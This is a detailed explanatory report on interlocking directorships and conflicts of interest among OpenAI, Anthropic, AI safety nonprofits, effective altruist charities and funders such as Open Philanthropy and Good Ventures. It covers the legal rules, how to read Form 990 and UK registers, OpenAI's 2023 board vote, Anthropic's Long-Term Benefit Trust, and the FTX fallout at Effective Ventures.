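# Interlocking directorships among AI labs, AI safety nonprofits, effective altruist charities and their funders

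## What is an interlocking directorship, and which public records reveal one?

An interlocking directorship exists when one person sits on the governing boards of two or more organizations at the same time. These overlaps are common among companies and charities, and most are lawful. They have drawn attention in AI because a fairly small group of people has governed, worked for or funded several of the organizations that build advanced AI, study its dangers or advise governments about it.

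This report covers four kinds of organization. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build and sell the models. AI safety nonprofits, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, research the risks, test models or argue for rules. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its charities, including the linked UK and US charities called Effective Ventures, run community projects and provide career advice. Funders pay for much of what the nonprofits and charities do.

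Much of that money starts at Good Ventures, the private foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's center on philanthropy, that the couple hired no foundation staff and instead built a separate project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. That project became Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy described Good Ventures as having no employees and relying on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

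Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend each grant, and a separate legal entity pays it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the payer may be the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts) or a social welfare organization called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. A search of tax returns for "Coefficient Giving" alone will therefore miss grants that its staff recommended.

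### Three grades of tie

The strongest tie is the interlocking directorship, and Tuna currently holds one. GiveWell (2017), in a statement last updated in December 2025, reports that she chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, also sits on Coefficient Giving's board. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures help pay GiveWell's operating costs, up to a cap of 20 percent, so Hassenfeld helps govern one of his organization's funders.

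A funder-staff seat is a seat on a grantee's board held by an employee of the funder. The employee does not govern the funder, but may know more about the grant than any of the funder's directors and may have recommended it. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* generally discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees or potential grantees, but allows it under certain conditions. It suggests that they instead attend as non-voting board observers or give detailed feedback.

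Any weaker connection is an indirect tie, such as a past job, an advisory role, a grant or a family relationship. For example, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists a grant of $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety. The grant links a lab's nonprofit parent to a safety organization financially, whether or not they share a director. None of the three grades is by itself evidence that anyone swayed a decision.

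### The legal rules

No general rule in US or UK law forbids a charity from sharing a director with its funder. The law mostly regulates what that director does.

In the United States, state law imposes a duty of loyalty on directors, which requires them to put an organization's interests ahead of their own and any other body's when they act for it. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a case about a parent company and its subsidiary, that a person who directs two companies owes undiluted loyalty to both. When a funder's director also governs a grantee, the two duties can conflict over the size of a grant or the terms of its renewal. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the person withdraws from the decision.

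UK law is more explicit about this situation. Section 175 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to avoid situations in which they have an interest that conflicts, or may conflict, with the company's interests, and it counts a conflict between two duties as a conflict of interest. The other directors can authorize the situation without counting the conflicted director's vote, but in a charitable company they can do so only if its constitution allows it. Effective Ventures' UK arm is a charitable company, so this rule applies to its trustees.

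Private foundations face a much harsher rule, a federal tax on self-dealing, which covers transactions between a foundation and its "disqualified persons". Under the Treasury regulation reproduced in Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4946-1 Definitions and Special Rules*, these include large donors, the foundation's managers, their family members, and companies in which such people hold more than 35 percent of the votes. Sales, loans and leases between a foundation and a disqualified person generally count as self-dealing, even on fair terms. The IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing* puts the tax at 10 percent of the amount involved for each year, then 200 percent if the person does not undo the transaction in time. Managers who knowingly take part owe 5 percent, up to $20,000 per act.

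The self-dealing rule generally does not cover a foundation's grant to a charity that shares a director with it, because the regulation excludes nearly all other charities from the class of disqualified persons for this purpose. IRS's *Private foundations* adds that a grant to a public charity is not self-dealing merely because one of the charity's directors is also a manager of the foundation or a substantial contributor to it. In a 1975 ruling, the agency cleared a grant to a hospital that shared two trustees with the foundation. IRS's *Rev. Rul. 82-136* (1982) went further and cleared a grant between two foundations with the same bank as sole trustee. The agency looks for private benefit. In a 1977 ruling, it objected to a foundation's grant to a charity that would guarantee student loans, because some of the borrowers could be disqualified persons.

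The rule is even less likely to cover board seats held by a funder's staff. The regulation does not count people as officers of a foundation if they can only recommend decisions and need a superior's approval to carry them out, so a Coefficient Giving employee who recommends a Good Ventures grant would probably not count as an officer of Good Ventures.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, is the only US statute here that bans shared directors outright, but only between competitors. According to the text in Justia's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024), it bars a person from serving as director or officer of two competing corporations if each is above a certain size. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) set that size at $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. The ban does not apply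 if the sales in which the two compete are under $5,440,200 for either company, under 2 percent of either company's total sales, or under 4 percent of each company's total sales. Section 8 could well cover a person on the boards of two rival AI labs, but it does not cover a director shared by a foundation and the charity it supports, because they do not compete for sales.

### Reading the filings field by field

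Form 990 is the public annual return of US tax-exempt organizations. Part VI, Part VII and Schedule L are the most relevant to board ties. OpenAI's return for 2023 is the example here.

Part VI covers governance. Line 1a gives the number of voting board members at the end of the year, and line 1b gives the number who are independent. OpenAI reported three on both lines. "Independent" here concerns only pay from the filer and dealings with it, so a major donor can still qualify. Line 2 covers family and business relationships among the filer's own directors, officers and key employees, and OpenAI reported none. A director's seat on another charity's board would not by itself change that answer. Line 12 covers the conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI answered that it had one, required annual disclosures and enforced compliance. It described the enforcement in one sentence on Schedule O, writing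 that the Secretary reminds board members and officers of the policy each year and answers questions. OpenAI had used the same sentence in its 2021 return.

Part VII is the place to start because it names everyone who served during the year. Its count can therefore differ sharply from line 1a. OpenAI's Part VII for 2023 lists 11 people who were directors at some point, compared with three at year's end, because the board turned over that November. Each entry gives a title, weekly hours and pay, but not the person's other board seats or outside employer. Line 5 comes closest to revealing a board seat held by a funder's employee, since the filer must disclose there whether an unrelated organization paid any listed person for services to the filer, and OpenAI answered no.

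Schedule L reports excessive benefits, loans, grants and business deals involving insiders, such as directors, founders, large donors, their relatives or companies they control. For 2023, OpenAI answered no to every question that would have required the schedule. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit returns, flags insider transactions for 2016 and 2017. An ordinary grant to a charity that shares a director with the filer would usually not appear on Schedule L, because sharing one director does not give anybody control of the charity.

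Private foundations file Form 990-PF instead. It lists the foundation's officers and directors, the recipient and amount of each grant, and the foundation's investments, so a reader can check whether the foundation holds a stake in a company that its grantees study. Part VI-B contains the self-dealing questions. To trace money, it is usually better to start with the funder's return, because the public copy of an ordinary charity's Form 990 omits donors' names.

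The UK keeps ongoing registers of company directors and charity trustees. Companies House, the company register, gives each director's name, month and year of birth, nationality, occupation, and dates of appointment and resignation, but not their employer. For example, Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* lists Eli Rose, a current director, as "Program Officer" without saying where he works. The Charity Commission's *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation* has a column for other trusteeships, which neither Form 990 nor Companies House offers on the same page. But it lists only current trustees and has no place for seats on US boards.

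### A worked example: Tasha McCauley

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, served on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Effective Ventures' UK charity. Her two terms overlapped from the later starting date to the earlier ending date.

ProPublica's list of OpenAI's returns includes McCauley for every year from 2018 to 2023 but not for 2017, which dates the start of her directorship only to the year. OpenAI's Schedule O for 2023 gives the exact end date, describing her as "Director Through November 29, 2023". Companies House records her appointment to the UK board on July 1, 2021 and her resignation on March 14, 2024.

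The overlap therefore runs from July 1, 2021 to November 29, 2023, just under 29 months. The vagueness about 2018 doesn't affect this, because the UK appointment came later. If the two McCauleys are the same person, the filings alone prove that this is an interlocking directorship in the full sense.

That last step takes some care. ProPublica's data spell the name "Mc Cauley", so an exact search can fail, and Form 990 has no birth date to compare with the one at Companies House. Other documents help connect the records. LittleSis, a hand-compiled database of ties among influential people, describes the Effective Ventures trustee as a tech entrepreneur, and OpenAI's announcement of November 17, 2023 used nearly the same words for its director. The charity's name also changed. Companies House records show that it was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until August 25, 2022, so a search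 of 2021 documents for "Effective Ventures" would not find the board that McCauley had joined. The company number, 07962181, stayed the same and is safer to search for.

LittleSis also shows why a compiled database is a poor substitute for the register. In November 2025 it still listed McCauley as the only board member of Effective Ventures, with no dates, about 20 months after she resigned. The charity's statement *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* had announced her departure in advance and confirmed that she had served since 2021.

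### Where the records run out

Delay is the most obvious problem. A US organization whose tax year ends in December has until mid-May to file, and an automatic extension takes it to mid-November. OpenAI used nearly all of that time for its 2021 return, which includes a schedule, *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), stamped November 15, 2022. A change of director in January can therefore take more than 22 months to appear in the tax record. UK filings usually come much faster, though Companies House records show that one resignation can reach different parts of the register months apart. The last row below concerns the register of people with significant control over a company, where Effective Ventures had listed its trustees.

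| Event | Date of event | Date signed or filed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, leaves OpenAI's board | Feb 6, 2023 | Nov 13, 2024 | 21 months |
| McCauley leaves OpenAI's board | Nov 29, 2023 | Nov 13, 2024 | 11½ months |
| McCauley leaves Effective Ventures' UK board | Mar 14, 2024 | Apr 17, 2024 | 34 days |
| McCauley ceases to be a person with significant control | Mar 14, 2024 | Oct 29, 2024 | 7½ months |

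Matching names is also slow, because no US register gives directors a public identifying number and a person's name can change from one return to the next. OpenAI's president is "Gregory Brockman" in the data for 2022 and "Greg Brockman See Schedule O" in the data for 2023. Software can suggest matches, but someone has to check them.

Some organizations do not file a Form 990. These include ordinary limited liability companies, and most of the Coefficient Giving staff who recommend grants work for one. Hassenfeld's seat on its board is public because Coefficient Giving and GiveWell chose to publish it. A project inside a larger charity, such as the careers adviser 80,000 Hours when it was part of Effective Ventures, has no return of its own. Nonprofits with income under $50,000 need only send the IRS a short electronic notice.

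Public records reveal the least about the labs. OpenAI's nonprofit parent files a Form 990, which reported nine voting board members for 2024, up from three a year earlier. Anthropic is a private company with no nonprofit parent, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects some of its directors files no Form 990. Anthropic had no public securities filing before October 2026, so for its first five years outsiders learned who sat on its board mainly from company announcements and the press.

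## Who has linked the funders and charities to the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI's best-documented tie to an EA funder began with a grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then wholly a nonprofit, at $10 million a year. Under the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director and a co-founder of GiveWell, would join OpenAI's board and help one other director oversee its safety and governance work.

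Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership than about what the money would buy. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London lab, best combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI with leading research and top staff, and it wanted to be close to at least one such lab. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a proposal that included the board seat.

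Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisors in ranking OpenAI so highly, and it consulted them about the grant. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisors it asked about their own employer, or whether Karnofsky recused himself, though these facts matter most for judging a conflict of interest.

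Karnofsky's place at OpenAI was a funder-staff seat. It was probably also an interlocking directorship, but with GiveWell rather than the funder, since GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, updated since) describes him as a member of GiveWell's board in June 2017.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask at each review whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but it does not appear to have published an answer. The seat is unusual among the ties in this report because the funder said openly that it wanted influence, yet outsiders still cannot tell how much it got.

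Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so if he had stayed, he would have been helping to govern a competitor of his wife's company. Helen Toner joined the board that September. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, but by then her tie to it was indirect, through her job at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had launched with a $55 million grant.

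### The vote to remove Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

Some critics blamed effective altruism for the board's vote to remove Altman. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested early in OpenAI, called it the directors' religion and said that its misapplication could have delayed the benefits of AI. Two of the directors had ties to the movement. McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures' UK charity at the time, and Toner had past ties to Open Philanthropy. A month before the vote, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's handling of its releases unfavorably with Anthropic's, and Altman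 had complained to her about it. After the vote, the board reportedly asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined.

The vote count weakens this theory. Toner and McCauley had two of the six votes, so they needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom held a post at an EA charity. D'Angelo did sit on the board of Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded and ran, but a business tie to a donor is weak evidence of a shared philosophy. Much of the case against Altman came from Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another.

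The directors' public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after her paper appeared, he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

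OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the old board's vote to remove Altman. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the vote resulted from a breakdown of trust. It did not attribute the vote to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary deserves some caution because OpenAI never released the full report, and the board that commissioned it had an interest in settling the matter.

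Toner and the new board disagreed about whether the firing was justified, but both accounts describe directors who had stopped trusting the chief executive. EA ties may have affected how seriously Toner and McCauley took misleading statements about safety, and the approach to Amodei shows that the board did not regard Anthropic as an ordinary rival. But no public evidence shows that an EA funder or charity directed any of the four votes.

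### Anthropic's early directors and investors

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. The stated reason for his resignation was that he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy.

Muehlhauser's seat at Anthropic resembles Karnofsky's at OpenAI, but Anthropic was a company with investors, including Moskovitz, who had joined its first large funding round in 2021. Muehlhauser therefore helped govern a company in which his employer's main donor had a financial stake. While he did so, his job was to recommend grants to people working on how governments should treat such companies. The grantmaking seems the more serious conflict of interest, because grantees might hesitate to criticize a lab that their grantmaker helped govern.

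Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a large donor to AI safety work, led the same 2021 round. Secondary accounts disagree about whether he was then a director of Anthropic or a board observer. Tallinn also sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit he co-founded, so only a directorship at Anthropic would have created an interlock. Without a company record from those years, it is safer to count him as a major investor with an indirect tie.

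### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's most unusual link to the charity world is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023. Anthropic argued that corporate law normally pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, and the trust is meant to counter that pressure. It owns a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but allows it to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had all advised Anthropic as outside counsel, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and then three.

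According to Anthropic, trustees own no equity in the company and receive pay only for their time. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company. A trustee is not a director, so a charity executive who serves on the trust does not create an interlocking directorship, though the trustees choose most of the company's directors.

| Trustee | Other post on joining | Time on the trust |
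|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 onward; now chair |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit | 2023 to April 2024 |
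| Zachary Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures' US charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 onward |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution; former Federal Reserve chair | Mid-2026 onward |
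| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | October 2026 onward |

The first five trustees had close ties to effective altruism. Robinson ran one of its main charities, Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and Bahl and Shah ran charities that GiveWell funded. Matheny had been founding director of the Georgetown center where Toner worked. Matheny left the trust to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

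Their departures left Shah, Bahl and Robinson as the only trustees from April 2024 until Fontaine arrived in June 2025. During that time the trust appointed two directors: Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic (2026) credits the trust with both choices. All three trustees came from charities with EA ties, and they chose two technology executives when they had their best opportunity to fill the board with people like themselves.

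The next two directors also came from business. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported the February appointment of Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic said his appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the board.

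Turnover has since made the trust look much less like an EA institution. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four members as of October: Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. Only Shah remains from the original five, although Fontaine's think tank has also received grants from Open Philanthropy. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His move raises a different worry about independence. The trust is supposed to be independent of management, but a trustee who hopes for a management job has a reason to keep the company happy. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar had the job in mind during his roughly seven months as a trustee.

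The newer criticism of the trust is almost the reverse of the complaint about EA influence. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its membership supports this, as no trustee since Christiano has been an AI alignment researcher.

### GiveWell's grants to the trustees' charities

GiveWell has disclosed ties to both the trust and Anthropic's board. As of February 2025, Daniela Amodei was Anthropic's president and sat on the boards of both Anthropic and GiveWell. Bahl and Shah were trustees at the time, and GiveWell had recommended grants to both of their charities.

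Amodei helped govern an organization that directs money to the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Evidence Action. The heads of those two charities, as trustees, helped choose some of Anthropic's directors, who help oversee the company's management, including Amodei. These ties could create a conflict of interest. A trustee could worry that appointing a director who was hard on management would endanger a grant, or Amodei could favor a grant to keep a trustee friendly.

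As a safeguard, Amodei takes no part in the GiveWell board's decisions about Bahl, Shah or the organizations they lead. GiveWell also points out that the trustees have no role in choosing Amodei as a director. That is true, but it does not fully answer the concern, because the directors they do choose still supervise her work as president. GiveWell does not mention Bahl or Shah recusing themselves in the same way at Anthropic.

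The dates of the grants to Shah's charity weaken the suspicion considerably:

| Date | Grant to the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Shah's position |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $10.4 million for a new incubator | Chief executive, about a year before the trust's launch |
| September 2023 | $6.6 million for diarrhea treatment in Bauchi, Nigeria | Trustee in the month the trust became public |
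| June 2024 | $15.1 million over five years for tuberculosis work in India | Trustee |

The first grant could not have been a reward for anything Shah did as a trustee. It does raise the question of whether his former job influenced GiveWell's decision, because he had been its managing director until April 2022 and it consulted him during its investigation only months after he left. GiveWell reports that he took no part in its discussions with his charity about the later grants, which total $21.7 million and overlapped with his time as a trustee.

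In this disclosure, GiveWell gives no sums for Evidence Action and does not say when Amodei joined its board. The disclosure therefore does not establish that she was a director when GiveWell made any of the three grants above. It does show that the positions overlapped in February 2025.

Part of the overlap ended when Bahl left the trust in January 2026. In October 2026, Shah still chaired the trust and ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative. GiveWell's May 2025 update listed Amodei as a board member, and if she is still on the board, the overlap involving Shah continues.

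### Paul Christiano's move to the OpenAI Foundation

Christiano has had a role in overseeing both labs. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and served on Anthropic's trust until April 2024. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's company, appointed him to its board. Because he had left Anthropic's trust about two years earlier, the two posts do not form an interlock.

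His new position is stronger than the word "observer" suggests. He is a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, but he is also a full member of the Foundation's board and sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI, including the company.

Christiano's tie to the government does overlap in time. He is still a senior technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute and the US agency that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal needs to be this broad because, if it covered only OpenAI, he could still help judge its competitors' models. But it also means the agency loses one of its best-known experts for a large part of its work.

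### Who controls Anthropic now?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 as part of its move to the stock market, lists Dario Amodei as a director and Daniela Amodei as chair of the board. Kahn counts seven seats. Assuming no unannounced changes, the other five belong to Kreps, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. None of those five came to the board from an EA charity or from Open Philanthropy.

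Under the registration, the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists the seven as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of them cannot agree, the share follows the votes of the public stockholders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the company for 90 days.

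The trust's power also has limits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own class of voting stock, side with them. The founders are therefore a bigger concern than the trustees' charities for anyone worried about concentrated influence at Anthropic.

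Two of the founders are siblings, and Karnofsky is now an employee. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. Anthropic had not announced the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it. US securities rules require a public company to disclose dealings above $120,000 in which a director's spouse has a material interest, which can include a salary. Going public therefore subjects Karnofsky's tie to the company to a formal disclosure rule for the first time.

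In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reported that the registration also revealed two irrevocable proxies, which give Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the votes of two charities that own its stock. The charities keep the financial benefit of their shares but cannot vote them against him, so their ownership adds to management's control rather than checking it.

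In 2017 a foundation's money brought its executive a seat at an AI lab, but money could now flow the other way. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, which makes the seven pledges worth roughly $112 billion. The company has also put another 5 percent of its shares, worth about $70 billion at that price, into a Public Benefit Fund that will donate to philanthropic organizations. If even a small part of these sums goes to AI safety nonprofits and EA charities, the people who run a lab will be among their largest funders.

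## Who has served both the funders and the charities they fund?

Effective Ventures is the best-documented case of people serving a charity and its funders at the same time. Its UK and US arms have separate boards, and both boards have included people who worked for Open Philanthropy or for the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it collapsed in November 2022.

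These boards governed many charitable projects. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) lists about a dozen that Effective Ventures legally sponsored when FTX collapsed, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, the grantmaker EA Funds and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches AI policy.

### Trustees with a post at a funder

Companies House gives exact dates of service for the UK board, but ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa* mostly gives only the tax years for the US board.

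| Trustee | UK board | US board | Post at a funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | Feb 2012 to Apr 2019; Jul 2021 to Aug 2023 | 2018 to Aug 2023 | Chief executive of the FTX Foundation; earlier on Open Philanthropy's staff |
| William MacAskill | Feb 2012 to Sep 2023 | 2016 or earlier to 2021 | Unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund |
| Claire Zabel | Jul 2019 to Mar 2024 | None listed | Grantmaker at Open Philanthropy |
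| Eli Rose | Feb 2024 onward | Apr 2023 to early 2024 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |

Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation while sitting on both boards, so he held at least a funder-staff seat. MacAskill's tie was indirect, because he only advised the Future Fund, which the foundation had created.

The registers do not confirm that Zabel and Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy. Companies House lists Zabel's occupation as "Trustee" and Beckstead's as "Researcher", with no employer for either. Zabel was a trustee for four years and eight months, but the filings do not show how much of that time she spent at Open Philanthropy. They also do not show whether Beckstead's job there overlapped with his first term.

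Bankman-Fried had also been a trustee. The US returns list him as an officer or board member until 2018 and as a former member in 2019, the year he founded FTX. He had therefore left the board about three years before FTX made the gifts that Effective Ventures later repaid. The returns also list McCauley on the US board in the year to June 2021, so her terms there and on OpenAI's board may have begun to overlap slightly before her UK appointment.

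### What happened after FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Effective Ventures' UK arm then held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, and it reported the situation to the Charity Commission, its regulator, eight days later. By December 2 it had excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on December 19, according to its *Charity Inquiry* (2024).

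The UK board had five trustees when FTX collapsed, and those recusals left only Zabel, McCauley and Owen Cotton-Barratt to make decisions about FTX. Cotton-Barratt resigned on February 11, 2023 for unrelated reasons, and the next trustee, Lincoln Quirk, a co-founder of the mobile money company Wave, joined on May 23. For the just over three months in between, the UK charity's decisions about FTX were made by two people, one of whom worked for another of its main funders.

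The US board was in a similar position. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, from April 2023, announced that Rose and Robinson had joined Beckstead and Nicole Ross. Beckstead could not take part in FTX matters, and Robinson and Ross were on the charity's staff. The only other trustee, Rose, worked for Open Philanthropy. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that all four were current or former Open Philanthropy staff and called this "a conflict of interest nightmare".

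Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Robinson, in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Halperin, who led the investigation, said the testimony at Bankman-Fried's trial was consistent with that finding. The investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege.

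Mintz's published finding covers only a small part of the problem, because trustees who know nothing of a crime can still be too close to a donor to question them properly. Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of the fraud was not the only concern. Another US trustee, Rebecca Kagan, had already resigned because she disagreed with the boards' strategy in the months after the collapse.

The Charity Commission found that the two trustees' FTX roles made it unclear at any given time whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity had rules on conflicts of interest but gave trustees and staff no formal training in them. Until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts. It had also failed to follow its own financial policies as its income grew.

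But the regulator found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX Foundation's money, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) quoted this finding in its response. The regulator's report does not mention Open Philanthropy, so it makes no finding about the seats held by that funder's staff.

Beckstead sat on the charity's board, but this did not protect its finances. Robinson wrote that in 2022 some projects spent money the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

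Both arms eventually settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate for $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The UK arm paid $4,246,503, which leaves about $22.5 million for the US arm, or 40 percent of the net assets it had reported for June 2022. Robinson said the money had come either from FTX or from a donor who supported its use for the settlement, but did not name the donor in the announcement. Habryka guessed in *Habryka's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was covering the US share.

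### New trustees and separate projects

By 2024, everyone who had been on either board when FTX collapsed had left. MacAskill stepped down in September 2023, partly because he still could not take part in much of the board's business, according to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*. *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* says that Zabel and McCauley had wanted to leave about a year before they did but stayed to guide the charity through the crisis.

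Effective Ventures also changed its procedures. New trustees fill in a form about investments, gifts and close relationships, and the boards ask about conflicts whenever they vote. Robinson worries slightly that trustees now recuse themselves too often, depriving the boards of useful votes.

He also found it hard to recruit people, because the boards met twice a week for many months and UK law makes it very difficult to pay trustees. Candidates who understand effective altruism are also more likely to have conflicts of interest, because the movement is small and its members often know one another. One of the new UK trustees, Patrick Gruban, had publicly criticized the charity's board the year before, according to *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board*.

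After the turnover, a funder's employee still served as a trustee. Rose moved from the US board to the UK board in February 2024. In August 2026, Effective Ventures' board page still listed him as one of three UK trustees and described him as a program officer at Coefficient Giving, working on building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks.

Several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Effective Ventures came from that same area of work:

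- Open Philanthropy recommended $2,750,000 to the US arm for general support. A secondary record dates the grant to February 2023, when Zabel was on the UK board.
- Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support EVF USA* describes a grant of $3,543,240, probably from November 2023, when Zabel was on the UK board and Rose on the US one. The UK arm received a separate grant at the same time.
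- Open Philanthropy later recommended $990,000 to the US arm to help the Centre for Effective Altruism become independent, again with a matching grant to the UK arm.

Rose was therefore helping to govern a charity that received money from his own department. None of this establishes that he or Zabel investigated these grants.

In December 2023, Robinson announced that all the projects would become independent. Most of them wanted this, and it would stop one project's legal or financial trouble from spreading to the rest. The Centre for Effective Altruism later announced its departure in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*.

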